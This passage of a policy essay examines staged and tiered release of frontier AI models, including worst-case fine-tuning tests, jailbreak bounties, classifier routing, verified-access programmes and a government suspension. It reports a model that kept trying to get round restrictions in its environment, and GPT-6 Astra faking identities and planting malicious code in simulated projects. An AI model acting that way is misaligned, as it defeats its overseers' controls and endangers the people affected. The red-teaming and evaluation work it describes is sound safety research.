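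So Snap finished a check well after launch that it should have completed beforehand, and British teenagers could use My AI in the meantime. The inquiry covered only data protection, so its result isn't evidence that the bot's advice was safe. The US Federal Trade Commission took up the broader question of safety in January 2025, when it referred to the Justice Department a complaint about alleged risks to young users.

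Companies have since become more careful about minors, mostly after launching their products. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, opened to the public in 2022 and stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they used the service and giving likely minors a more restricted version. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists further protections for teenagers announced on 30 October 2026.

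Estimating ages is better than trusting a birth date a child typed in, but some estimates will be wrong. If a service has 10 million teenage users and correctly identifies 95% of them, half a million will still get the adult version. A developer could avoid this by launching to verified adults first and admitting teenagers once it has evidence from tests designed for them. Few companies have done this, probably because they would lose users.

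### Whether the public agreed to be testers

When a company uses the public's experience to test its product, the public is taking part in a kind of experiment. Researchers who experiment on people normally have to tell them what the study is, explain the risks, and let them leave. ChatGPT's launch met some of that standard. OpenAI told people that it wanted their feedback, listed several of the system's faults, and let them choose whether to use it. It was less open about their data, which was one of the Italian regulator's complaints. My AI did far worse, since it appeared in the app without users asking for it and most couldn't remove it.

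Users' consent doesn't cover the other people a system affects. The Stack Overflow volunteers who cleaned up after ChatGPT, the client whose lawyers filed the invented cases, and the people whom strangers digitally undressed with Grok hadn't agreed to any of it. Terms of use can't fix this, because these people never saw them.

Requiring everyone affected to agree would rule out almost any new technology, including cars and telephones. Altman also argues that withholding AI imposes a choice on people. Stanciuc reports that Altman called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" for a single lab to hold the technology and share out the gains. Altman has a point, since someone who might have got useful medical advice from a chatbot wasn't consulted about the delay either.

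That reply supports letting the public decide, though, rather than letting OpenAI decide on its behalf. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that societies would have to find democratic ways to settle such trade-offs. Until they do, a developer could reasonably use the public to find faults whose victims it can identify and compensate. Those include a wrong answer about a refund, but not a stolen identity or a teenager's suicide.

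### Testing a model before giving it away

A developer cannot reverse the release of open weights, so it needs much stronger evidence beforehand. OpenAI delayed two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in July 2025 for extra safety tests and published them on 5 August.

For the main test, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI assumed that somebody would deliberately misuse the larger model. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the most dangerous versions they could, then measured what those versions could do (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

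1. They trained the model further to comply with harmful requests, until it almost never refused.
2. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating biological threats, let it browse the web, and rewarded it for good results.
3. For hacking, they trained it to work as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the strongest open-weight models from other developers.

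The altered versions did worse in both fields than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level at which its safety rules require strong safeguards. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable than the open models people could already download. These findings contributed to the decision to publish. Three groups of outside experts had also reviewed the method.

This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses bad requests, because removing refusals is one of the first things a serious attacker would do. Wallace and colleagues were looking for an upper limit on how much gpt-oss could help an attacker, which a laboratory can estimate without guessing what each attacker has in mind. OpenAI can therefore hold that laboratory tests miss real uses and still consistently rely on this one before an irreversible release, since it doesn't depend on predicting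 how people would use the model.

The limit applies only to the two fields they tested and the methods they had in 2025. Somebody may find a better way to train the same weights next year, when the weights will still be available. The comparison with o3 left less room for error than it might seem, because in July OpenAI had begun, as a precaution, to treat another product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. The comparison with other open models is reassuring only to the extent that those models are safe.

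After releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new faults in it. Their findings could improve the next model, but not the copies people have already downloaded. The premise that harm is reversible is therefore false for open weights, so the decision has to be based on the estimate of how bad the harm could be.

### When models improve in jumps

The remaining premises, that lessons transfer and that society has time to adapt, both depend on how models improve. In 2026 OpenAI found that some lessons from its older models did not carry over to a model it built for very long tasks. The older models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction in their working environment, but OpenAI reports that the new model often kept trying to get round such restrictions. The older models' clean record was partly due to their tendency to give up.

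Other lessons did carry over. OpenAI found that improving results on tests built from the new model's failures led to safer behaviour in use. It also replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. But these results came from the same model, only weeks later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft.

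In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi disputes several assumptions behind OpenAI's position. One weak point is the assumption that steady progress has steady consequences. Suppose a model must get 50 steps in a row right to break into a company's network, with the same chance of success at each step and no retries.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 50 |
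|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 78% |

A developer who measured single steps would see the success rate rise gradually from 90% to 95% to 99%, while whole attacks went from almost impossible to likely. If 100 attackers each made one attempt with the 90% model, there would be about a 60% chance that all of them failed, and the developer might conclude from real use that the danger was theoretical. With the 99% model, about 60 of them would succeed. These numbers are only an illustration of how a continuous improvement can look like a leap, because real attacks allow retries and have steps of unequal difficulty.

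Something similar happened with hacking ability in 2026, when Mythos Preview turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks far more often than Claude Opus 4.6 had. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level, meaning that it can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into attacks by itself, given suitable tools and access. A developer could not have prepared for that ability by spending years watching people use ChatGPT for homework and spam.

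To its credit, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is some evidence against Brundage's fear that the company would keep releasing models until somebody proved an immediate danger.

Society has adapted more slowly than the models have improved. The European ban on tools for making fake nude images took effect about eleven months after Grok's users flooded X with such images. OpenAI's first Critical model arrived during that time. Altman said in August that society's "built-in inertia" was probably a good feature, as Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) reports. Inertia may be good because it stops institutions from overreacting to every new product. But it also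 limits how quickly they can respond to a real danger, and releasing models faster doesn't raise that limit.

OpenAI's leaders now doubt that people are keeping up with AI progress. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), worried that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He wrote that OpenAI would withhold further scaling, alone if necessary, and that broader interventions were needed. Altman said the same week that much more capable models were coming and would be "sobering for everybody", as reported by Allen (2026) in *Axios interview*.

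If companies kept their strongest models secret, governments and schools would have even less time to get ready. But people can learn what a model does without all being able to use it. Anthropic published what Mythos Preview could do while giving it only to selected defenders, who began repairing software. The need to adapt is therefore a good argument for telling the public about a new ability early, but a weaker one for giving it to everyone at the same time.

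### When the next model is only slightly better

A narrower case for skipping the stages doesn't depend on all four premises. Most new models are only slightly better than ones already on sale. An attacker who can't get the new one for a month will use the old one and lose very little, so a long closed beta delays ordinary users and adds little protection. Staging also matters less if the developer's tests bring out a model's full abilities, its safeguards resist jailbreaks, and its staff watch for misuse, because a small first audience may then find few remaining problems.

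Opening to everyone at once is right for many releases. The conditions are that a comparable model is already public, the improvement is small on the dangerous tasks and not just on average, and the developer can still withdraw the model. The new version must also add no new functions and reach no new group of users. An update that makes Larch a little better at spreadsheets meets all of these conditions, so it doesn't need to go to 30 vetted security firms first.

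The conditions fail more easily than they seem to. A model can be only slightly better than the last and still be the first to finish a whole attack, as the table of 50 steps shows. Small improvements also compound. If each new version of Larch is 10% better than the one before at some dangerous task, no comparison between consecutive versions will look alarming, but after ten updates Larch will be 2.6 times as good at that task as the version the company last tested thoroughly. The company should compare each release with that thoroughly tested version.

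Behaviour can also change while ability hardly changes. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter people was minor, and Grok was no more intelligent than before when it started praising Hitler. Comparing abilities would have revealed no cause for concern in either case. A canary release is usually enough for small updates because it takes hours or days instead of months and can catch a change in behaviour. This requires measuring more than whether users like the update.

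## Giving different audiences different versions of one model

Tiered access lets a developer offer a model to everyone while reserving its most dangerous functions for vetted users. The developer then needs evidence that the safeguards on the public version withstand attempts to bypass them, and that its vetting keeps the less restricted version from people who would misuse it.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

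On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, Anthropic launched a successor as Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both versions use the same underlying model but have different safety classifiers around it. They have the same price, which is less than half that of Mythos Preview.

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user is notified. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

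Switching flagged requests to Opus 4.8 is a clever alternative to refusing them. The public could already use Opus 4.8, so an attacker gets no more help than was available before the launch, while a harmless user still gets a decent answer. Notifying users of the switch also shows attackers which requests were flagged, but without the notice, ordinary users would not know that a weaker model had answered them.

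The biology and chemistry classifiers are especially broad. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, so it routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. One reason was a test involving a simple virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Without special training, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the way the virus's shell assembles. That skill is useful in medicine, but it could also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

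Anthropic lifts safeguards by subject. Its security partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. A small number of biologists were due to get the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones, so a thief who stole a biologist's password would not get a hacking tool.

At launch, outsiders couldn't apply for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it would add partners in consultation with the US government and later open a programme that security organisations could apply to. A shortage of computing capacity also limited who could use Fable 5. Subscribers were to have it at no extra cost until 22 June and then pay for what they used. Anthropic suspended both models that month and later restored them.

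### The evidence for opening the model to everyone

Anthropic gave five main pieces of evidence that its safeguards were now strong enough for a general release.

| Test | Result | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, with no attempt to get round the safeguards | Fable 5 made no progress | The classifiers recognise attacks that nobody disguises |
| An automated attacker with 400 turns, which could start again when blocked | Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public models | The safeguards had improved, at least on mostly simple tasks |
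| Single harmful requests from an outside partner, with and without 30 published jailbreak methods | Fable 5 complied with none | Known methods fail when the attacker sends only one message |
| An outside bug bounty lasting more than 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Success is not very common among testers of that skill |
| Outside specialists working on long tasks, including the UK AI Security Institute | No universal jailbreak, but the institute made progress towards one | How far experts can get in a limited time |

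Fable 5's bounty is less reassuring than it sounds. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success are compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak about every 330 hours. In Anthropic's public challenge of 2025, participants found one in about 3,700 hours. If Fable 5's safeguards were no better than the ones broken in that challenge, a 1,000-hour bounty would still have found nothing about 76% of the time.

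The British institute's result is more informative because the institute got partway to a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic calls a brief initial testing window. It may have been a day from success, or the last step may have been nearly impossible. Either way, the result is a reason to expect that a skilled team with plenty of time might get through. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that weakened its own case.

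Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. That is a sensible goal for a hosted model, which the developer can keep repairing. But the tests in the table measure only how hard the safeguards are to break, and Anthropic's argument depends just as heavily on how quickly it would notice that somebody had broken them.

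The nine weeks of restricted access probably contributed little to this evidence. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview to find and attack flaws, which is what the new classifiers were meant to prevent. Their work showed what the model could do, but not whether the public version would refuse to do it. A developer that plans to widen access with new safeguards could first test those safeguards on a group of ordinary users, which would at least show how often they block harmless work.

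### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began to vary its safeguards by user in February 2026, with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals when they asked for help with security work, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models.

On 14 April, a week after Mythos Preview was announced, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out an expansion of access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. OpenAI argued that risk depends on the user as well as the model. It also thought that deciding centrally who may defend themselves was impractical and inappropriate for a company, and wanted to use objective criteria that it could increasingly automate.

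Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's list of about 40 organisations. Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Yet OpenAI still chose who got the top level of access. At first, it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work, only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. It expected vetting new users to take time.

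By May, the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them using a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites.

- GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards refuses to write a working attack on the flaw. It offers defensive help instead, such as a program that checks for affected versions.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the attack, so that a defender can check whether a repair works. It declines to run the attack against a live system.
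- GPT-5.5-Cyber also runs it against a live system, for people whose job is to test networks with the owner's permission. OpenAI previewed this version with defenders of critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's safeguards still block users approved for Trusted Access from using the model to steal passwords, spread malicious software or attack other people's systems. These blocks matter because a person can pass an identity check honestly and then misuse the model.

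OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model in its most permissive tier, to be more willing than the public model to do security work, though not much better at it. This extra training can change other behaviour too, so test results from the public model may not fully apply. Anthropic avoids most of this problem by removing classifiers without changing the model. It tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour and reasoned that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same.

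OpenAI also warned that it might limit permissive models where it can't see how people use them. One such case is zero data retention, where the developer doesn't keep a customer's requests and answers. Another is access through a different company's platform, where OpenAI may know little about the user or their purpose. An identity check happens before the work starts, so a company that can't see the work has little chance of discovering that it approved the wrong person.

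### GPT-6 Astra reaches paying customers

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated "Critical" for hacking ability. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI reported that in tests by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

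Outside tests also found a large but less complete improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the security firm's "Hard" challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. A model can therefore be dangerous enough to need restrictions and still fail against some targets.

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it promised access over the following days to paying ChatGPT customers and through its API and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon. Astra was off for large businesses until an administrator enabled it. A few days with selected organisations can reveal a fault that many users encounter immediately, but not one that takes weeks to appear. OpenAI was relying mostly on its earlier tests and the restrictions it kept in place.

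The version for paying customers could review code for security problems and write fixes, but it refused more advanced tasks, such as writing an attack to demonstrate a flaw. A small group of testers got those functions first. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak, its trusted-access programme, and within weeks to add tasks such as analysing malicious software.

OpenAI also created what amounts to a tier below the ordinary one. If OpenAI judges that an account poses a higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of security requests from that account. This lets the company respond to suspicious behaviour without closing the account, which limits the damage if the suspicion is wrong.

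This lower tier also makes repeated attempts harder. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent and there were no other safeguards, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success after eight attempts with Astra, and a 65% chance after only two with Sol. Astra's refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker, but each failed attempt gives OpenAI's other classifiers another chance to flag the account.

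Vetting users doesn't protect anyone from a model that misbehaves by itself. On 29 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra had created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. No real systems were involved. Because a model could do this during a legitimate task for an honest customer, OpenAI monitors Astra's own conduct whenever customers let it use tools, as it does when Astra is used inside the company. OpenAI accepts that this takes significant computing power.

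### The British test of an unguarded Astra

The AI Security Institute tested how much the safeguards on these models were holding back. In December it published the results of Zero Energy, a simulated company network that models had to break into without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

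| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this one network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on it were below about 78%, such a streak would happen less than 5% of the time. The institute had made this test harder than its earlier ones by not planting a weakness for the models to find. The network followed many standard defensive practices, and experts had reviewed its design.

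Other conditions made the attack easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defences but no security staff to monitor it and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so although they had no passwords, they effectively started inside the network. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access. The institute plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately in the next version of its test.

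The institute switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for its tests, and this is the test condition that matters most for tiered access. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on. The results are better read as an estimate of what an attacker could gain by getting hold of an unguarded version. A typical success cost $168, which would deter almost nobody, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on the safeguards and the vetting.

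OpenAI gives approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer requests than the public one, but still monitors it. This puts it between the public version and the one the institute tested. An attack that takes 15 hours would give OpenAI many chances to detect it, whereas nobody was trying to stop the model in the institute's test.

The test took place from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. OpenAI told The Guardian that the institute had tested a pre-launch version, and that the company then released the model with tighter safeguards for riskier security work and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. Outside tests should feed into releases this way, although the public learned the results only two weeks after the model became available to them.

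### Choosing defenders or checking applicants

Limiting access to a few chosen organisations works well for jobs that need doing only once, such as repairing a flaw in a popular browser. Only a few people need the model to make the repair, which then protects everyone who installs it.

But many defensive jobs have to be done separately in each organisation. Microsoft and Apple won't find the badly configured server in a particular hospital or check whether intruders have entered a town council's network. Broad verified access is better for this work because it includes small security firms, independent researchers and the staff of organisations that would never be on a list of 50 launch partners.

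A broad programme also excludes some people. An automated check may reject someone whose documents it can't read, and some security researchers prefer to work under pseudonyms. Others may need the model during an attack, when they can't wait for approval.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a less restricted version of Larch, of whom 100 are criminals and 9,900 are honest defenders. If the company's check turns away 95% of the criminals and 5% of the defenders, it admits five criminals and excludes 495 defenders. A stricter check would admit fewer criminals but exclude more defenders. A short list of approved users would avoid admitting criminals, but it would also exclude most of the defenders.

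The short list is also less exclusive than it looks, because the developer usually vets the organisations, not each employee who gets access. Mythos Preview leaked even though Anthropic had chosen every partner.

Identity checks have several weaknesses. A criminal can use stolen documents or set up a shell company. A genuine user can lend an account to a colleague who never applied, or lose it to a fake login page. Since 1 June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on login protections that resist such pages. Organisations can instead confirm that their own login systems have similar protection. This makes stolen passwords much less useful, but it doesn't stop users from lending their accounts.

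Even a perfect identity check would not show that someone has permission to attack a particular system. A licensed security tester with a clean record might still use the model to attack a former employer. OpenAI accepts that wider access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether the work is authorised. A developer could partly address this by having approved users register the networks they are allowed to test and blocking attacks on any others.

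I think the two approaches mostly suit different tasks. A short list gets most of the benefit with less risk when the task is finding new flaws in widely used software. Verified access is better for testing a repair or analysing a suspicious file, provided that the tier doesn't also allow attacks on strangers' live systems.

### What blocked work costs

Safeguards that affect fewer than 5% of sessions can still shut some people out almost completely. Suppose biologists and security specialists account for 4% of Fable 5's sessions, and the classifiers trigger in all of them. If the classifiers also trigger in 1% of everyone else's sessions, the overall rate is still just under 5%. The product could then work well for most people but be no better than the older model for the scientists who might benefit most from the new one.

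Most people whose sessions are flagged are probably harmless. If one session in 1,000 is malicious and the classifiers flag 5% of all sessions, including every malicious one, 98% of the flagged sessions are not malicious. Some of these flags are mistakes, such as a flag on a question about a harmless program. Others are on requests that the developer deliberately blocks because it can't tell whether a defender or an attacker sent them. Better classifiers can reduce the mistakes, but separating defenders from attackers usually requires knowing something about the user, which vetting can provide.

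The disruption to users also depends on what happens after a flag. Fable 5's users get an answer from a weaker model. With Astra, OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions may pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex and prompt the user to review it. In the API, the task stops, so a company that left Astra working overnight could find the job unfinished in the morning. OpenAI warned that its checks might also interrupt long-running work and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

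A refusal can be a safety problem for defenders. Some of OpenAI's security partners complained that earlier models refused to answer questions useful for both attack and defence. A defender who follows the rules has to rephrase the question or apply for access, while a criminal may turn to an open-weight model with no safeguards. The delay does the most harm when an attack is already under way.

Anthropic has published one small measurement of how much its safeguards lower performance on scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, the company reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, the newest versions, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The 0.7-point difference is tiny, but the test covers many sciences, so it is weak evidence of how much the safeguards affect a virologist's daily work.

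### Thirty days of customers' records

With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began to require all customers to let it keep their requests and the answers for 30 days, even when they reached the model through another company's platform. It promised not to train models on these records, to log every time an employee looked at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases.

The records help with attacks that are spread across many requests. Somebody can divide harmful work into innocent-looking pieces, and a classifier that checks one piece at a time may let them all through. With a month of records, Anthropic can connect the pieces, find out how a new jailbreak worked and check whether anyone else has used it. It can also study false alarms, which may eventually help the classifiers block less legitimate work.

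This reduces customers' privacy. A hospital or law firm may have promised its clients that nobody else will keep their information. Security teams have a particular reason to worry, because their conversations with Mythos 5 may describe flaws they haven't fixed yet. The serious flaws found by Anthropic's open-source scans took two weeks to patch on average, so a thief who stole a 30-day archive could find many unpatched flaws.

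By November, Anthropic had made exceptions. It was preparing a system that stores the records on the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated safety checks there. Until that system is ready, eligible members of its verification programme for security teams can keep zero data retention for Mythos 5.2 if they already had it. As a result, some of the people subject to the fewest safeguards also leave the fewest records. Anthropic's vetting of these customers lowers the risk, but if an intruder took over one of their accounts, it would be much harder to work out what the intruder had done.

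OpenAI supports zero data retention for eligible API customers of the ordinary Astra, and is testing its own way to monitor for misuse while preserving privacy. Zero data retention is easier to defend for the ordinary version because it refuses advanced hacking tasks. OpenAI warned in April that users who want fewer safeguards should generally accept more monitoring, which still makes sense for the permissive versions.

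### Restrictions spread to everyday models

Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes now look much more alike than they did in April. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through either the Cyber Verification Program, for security teams, or the Life Sciences Verification Program, for biomedical researchers. Anthropic has moved from inviting partners towards accepting applications. It still vets organisations, though, while OpenAI's programme also admits individuals.

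Anthropic's security programme now also covers cheaper models outside the Mythos class. Approved teams can apply for advanced hacking functions on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Test results show why these models need restrictions too. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to a few vetted organisations. Opus 5.5 also did better at rediscovering known software flaws and at designing proteins.

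The same thing happened at OpenAI, where by mid-November the Critical rating also applied to GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as a model for everyday work. A developer that restricts only a particular product will soon be selling the same dangerous abilities under another name. It has to test every new model for those abilities, even the lower-end ones, and apply the safeguards and vetting to any model where it finds them.

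## When a government decides who gets access first

In June 2026 the US government twice changed who could use new AI models. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to cut off foreign users, which led the company to withdraw both models from everyone. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom officials had approved. President Trump had just signed an order describing government review of new models as voluntary.

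### The executive order of 2 June

The text of the order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer do three things:

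1. ask the government whether a model under development is covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
3. work with the government to choose those partners

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, who may have the model for weeks before the public does. News reports, including O'Brien's, described the 30 days as coming before public release. A developer that used the full 30 days and then ran a four-week trial with partners would reach the public about two months after handing the model over to the government. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

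The order also states that it must not be read as creating a mandatory licence for new models. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the order couldn't have created one anyway, because it cites no statute that would allow one and courts would quickly block the attempt.

The tests cover only hacking, so a model would not become a covered model for flattering its users into delusions or helping someone design a biological virus.

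### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched both models on 9 June, after testers, including the US government, spent weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, then found a way to bypass some of the safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, and gave no details of the security concern. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

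Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. An IP address shows a user's approximate location but not their nationality. If 100 million users were foreign nationals, even a check that caught 99% of them would have left a million with access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that many requests come through other companies' software, so those companies might have had to check their own users too. It calls the case the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

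| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected defenders |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

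Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites Politico for the claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If so, the government tried a milder step first, although a few hours is very little time to assess a technical finding.

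The order was a poor match for the danger, because officials were worried about help with hacking but restricted access by nationality. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have used the model to help repair it. The Atlantic Council points out that export controls normally target defined uses, such as developing a weapon. Fable 5 already passed flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could probably have sent all security requests there for a few days without affecting anyone else's work.

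Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first. Bove reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to it while the public was still waiting for Fable 5. This order is understandable because the government knew who the Mythos 5 users were and could rely on their identity instead of on classifiers. But the approval covered only American organisations. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other security partners, including the foreign ones.

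### How serious the bypass was

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

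Anthropic classed the finding as minor. As a safety margin, it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, the bypass let through requests within this margin but didn't give access to the model's dangerous abilities.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders mostly agreed. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making a similar argument. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models pose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing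 body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The comparison with weaker models shows that the bypass gave attackers nothing new on those flaws, but it doesn't by itself show that the same method would have failed on harder ones, where the model underneath Fable 5 is far better than its rivals. It was reasonable for officials to worry about that possibility on 12 June. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's stronger abilities, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the end of the month.

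Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws anyway. By Anthropic's own account, then, the classifier barely limited what an attacker could do, and it made Fable 5 flag harmless coding work more often. It improved security only if someone could have extended the technique to more dangerous tasks.

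### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Developers had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was, and governments had no agreed point at which to act, so the same finding could look like a routine fault to Anthropic and a national security emergency to the Commerce Department. Anthropic complained that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak as an emergency, no frontier developer could release anything. It has begun drafting a scale of jailbreak severity, based on four criteria, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

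| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

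The first two criteria measure what an attacker gets from a jailbreak, and the other two measure how soon it could cause real harm. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. Anthropic published no scores for the other two.

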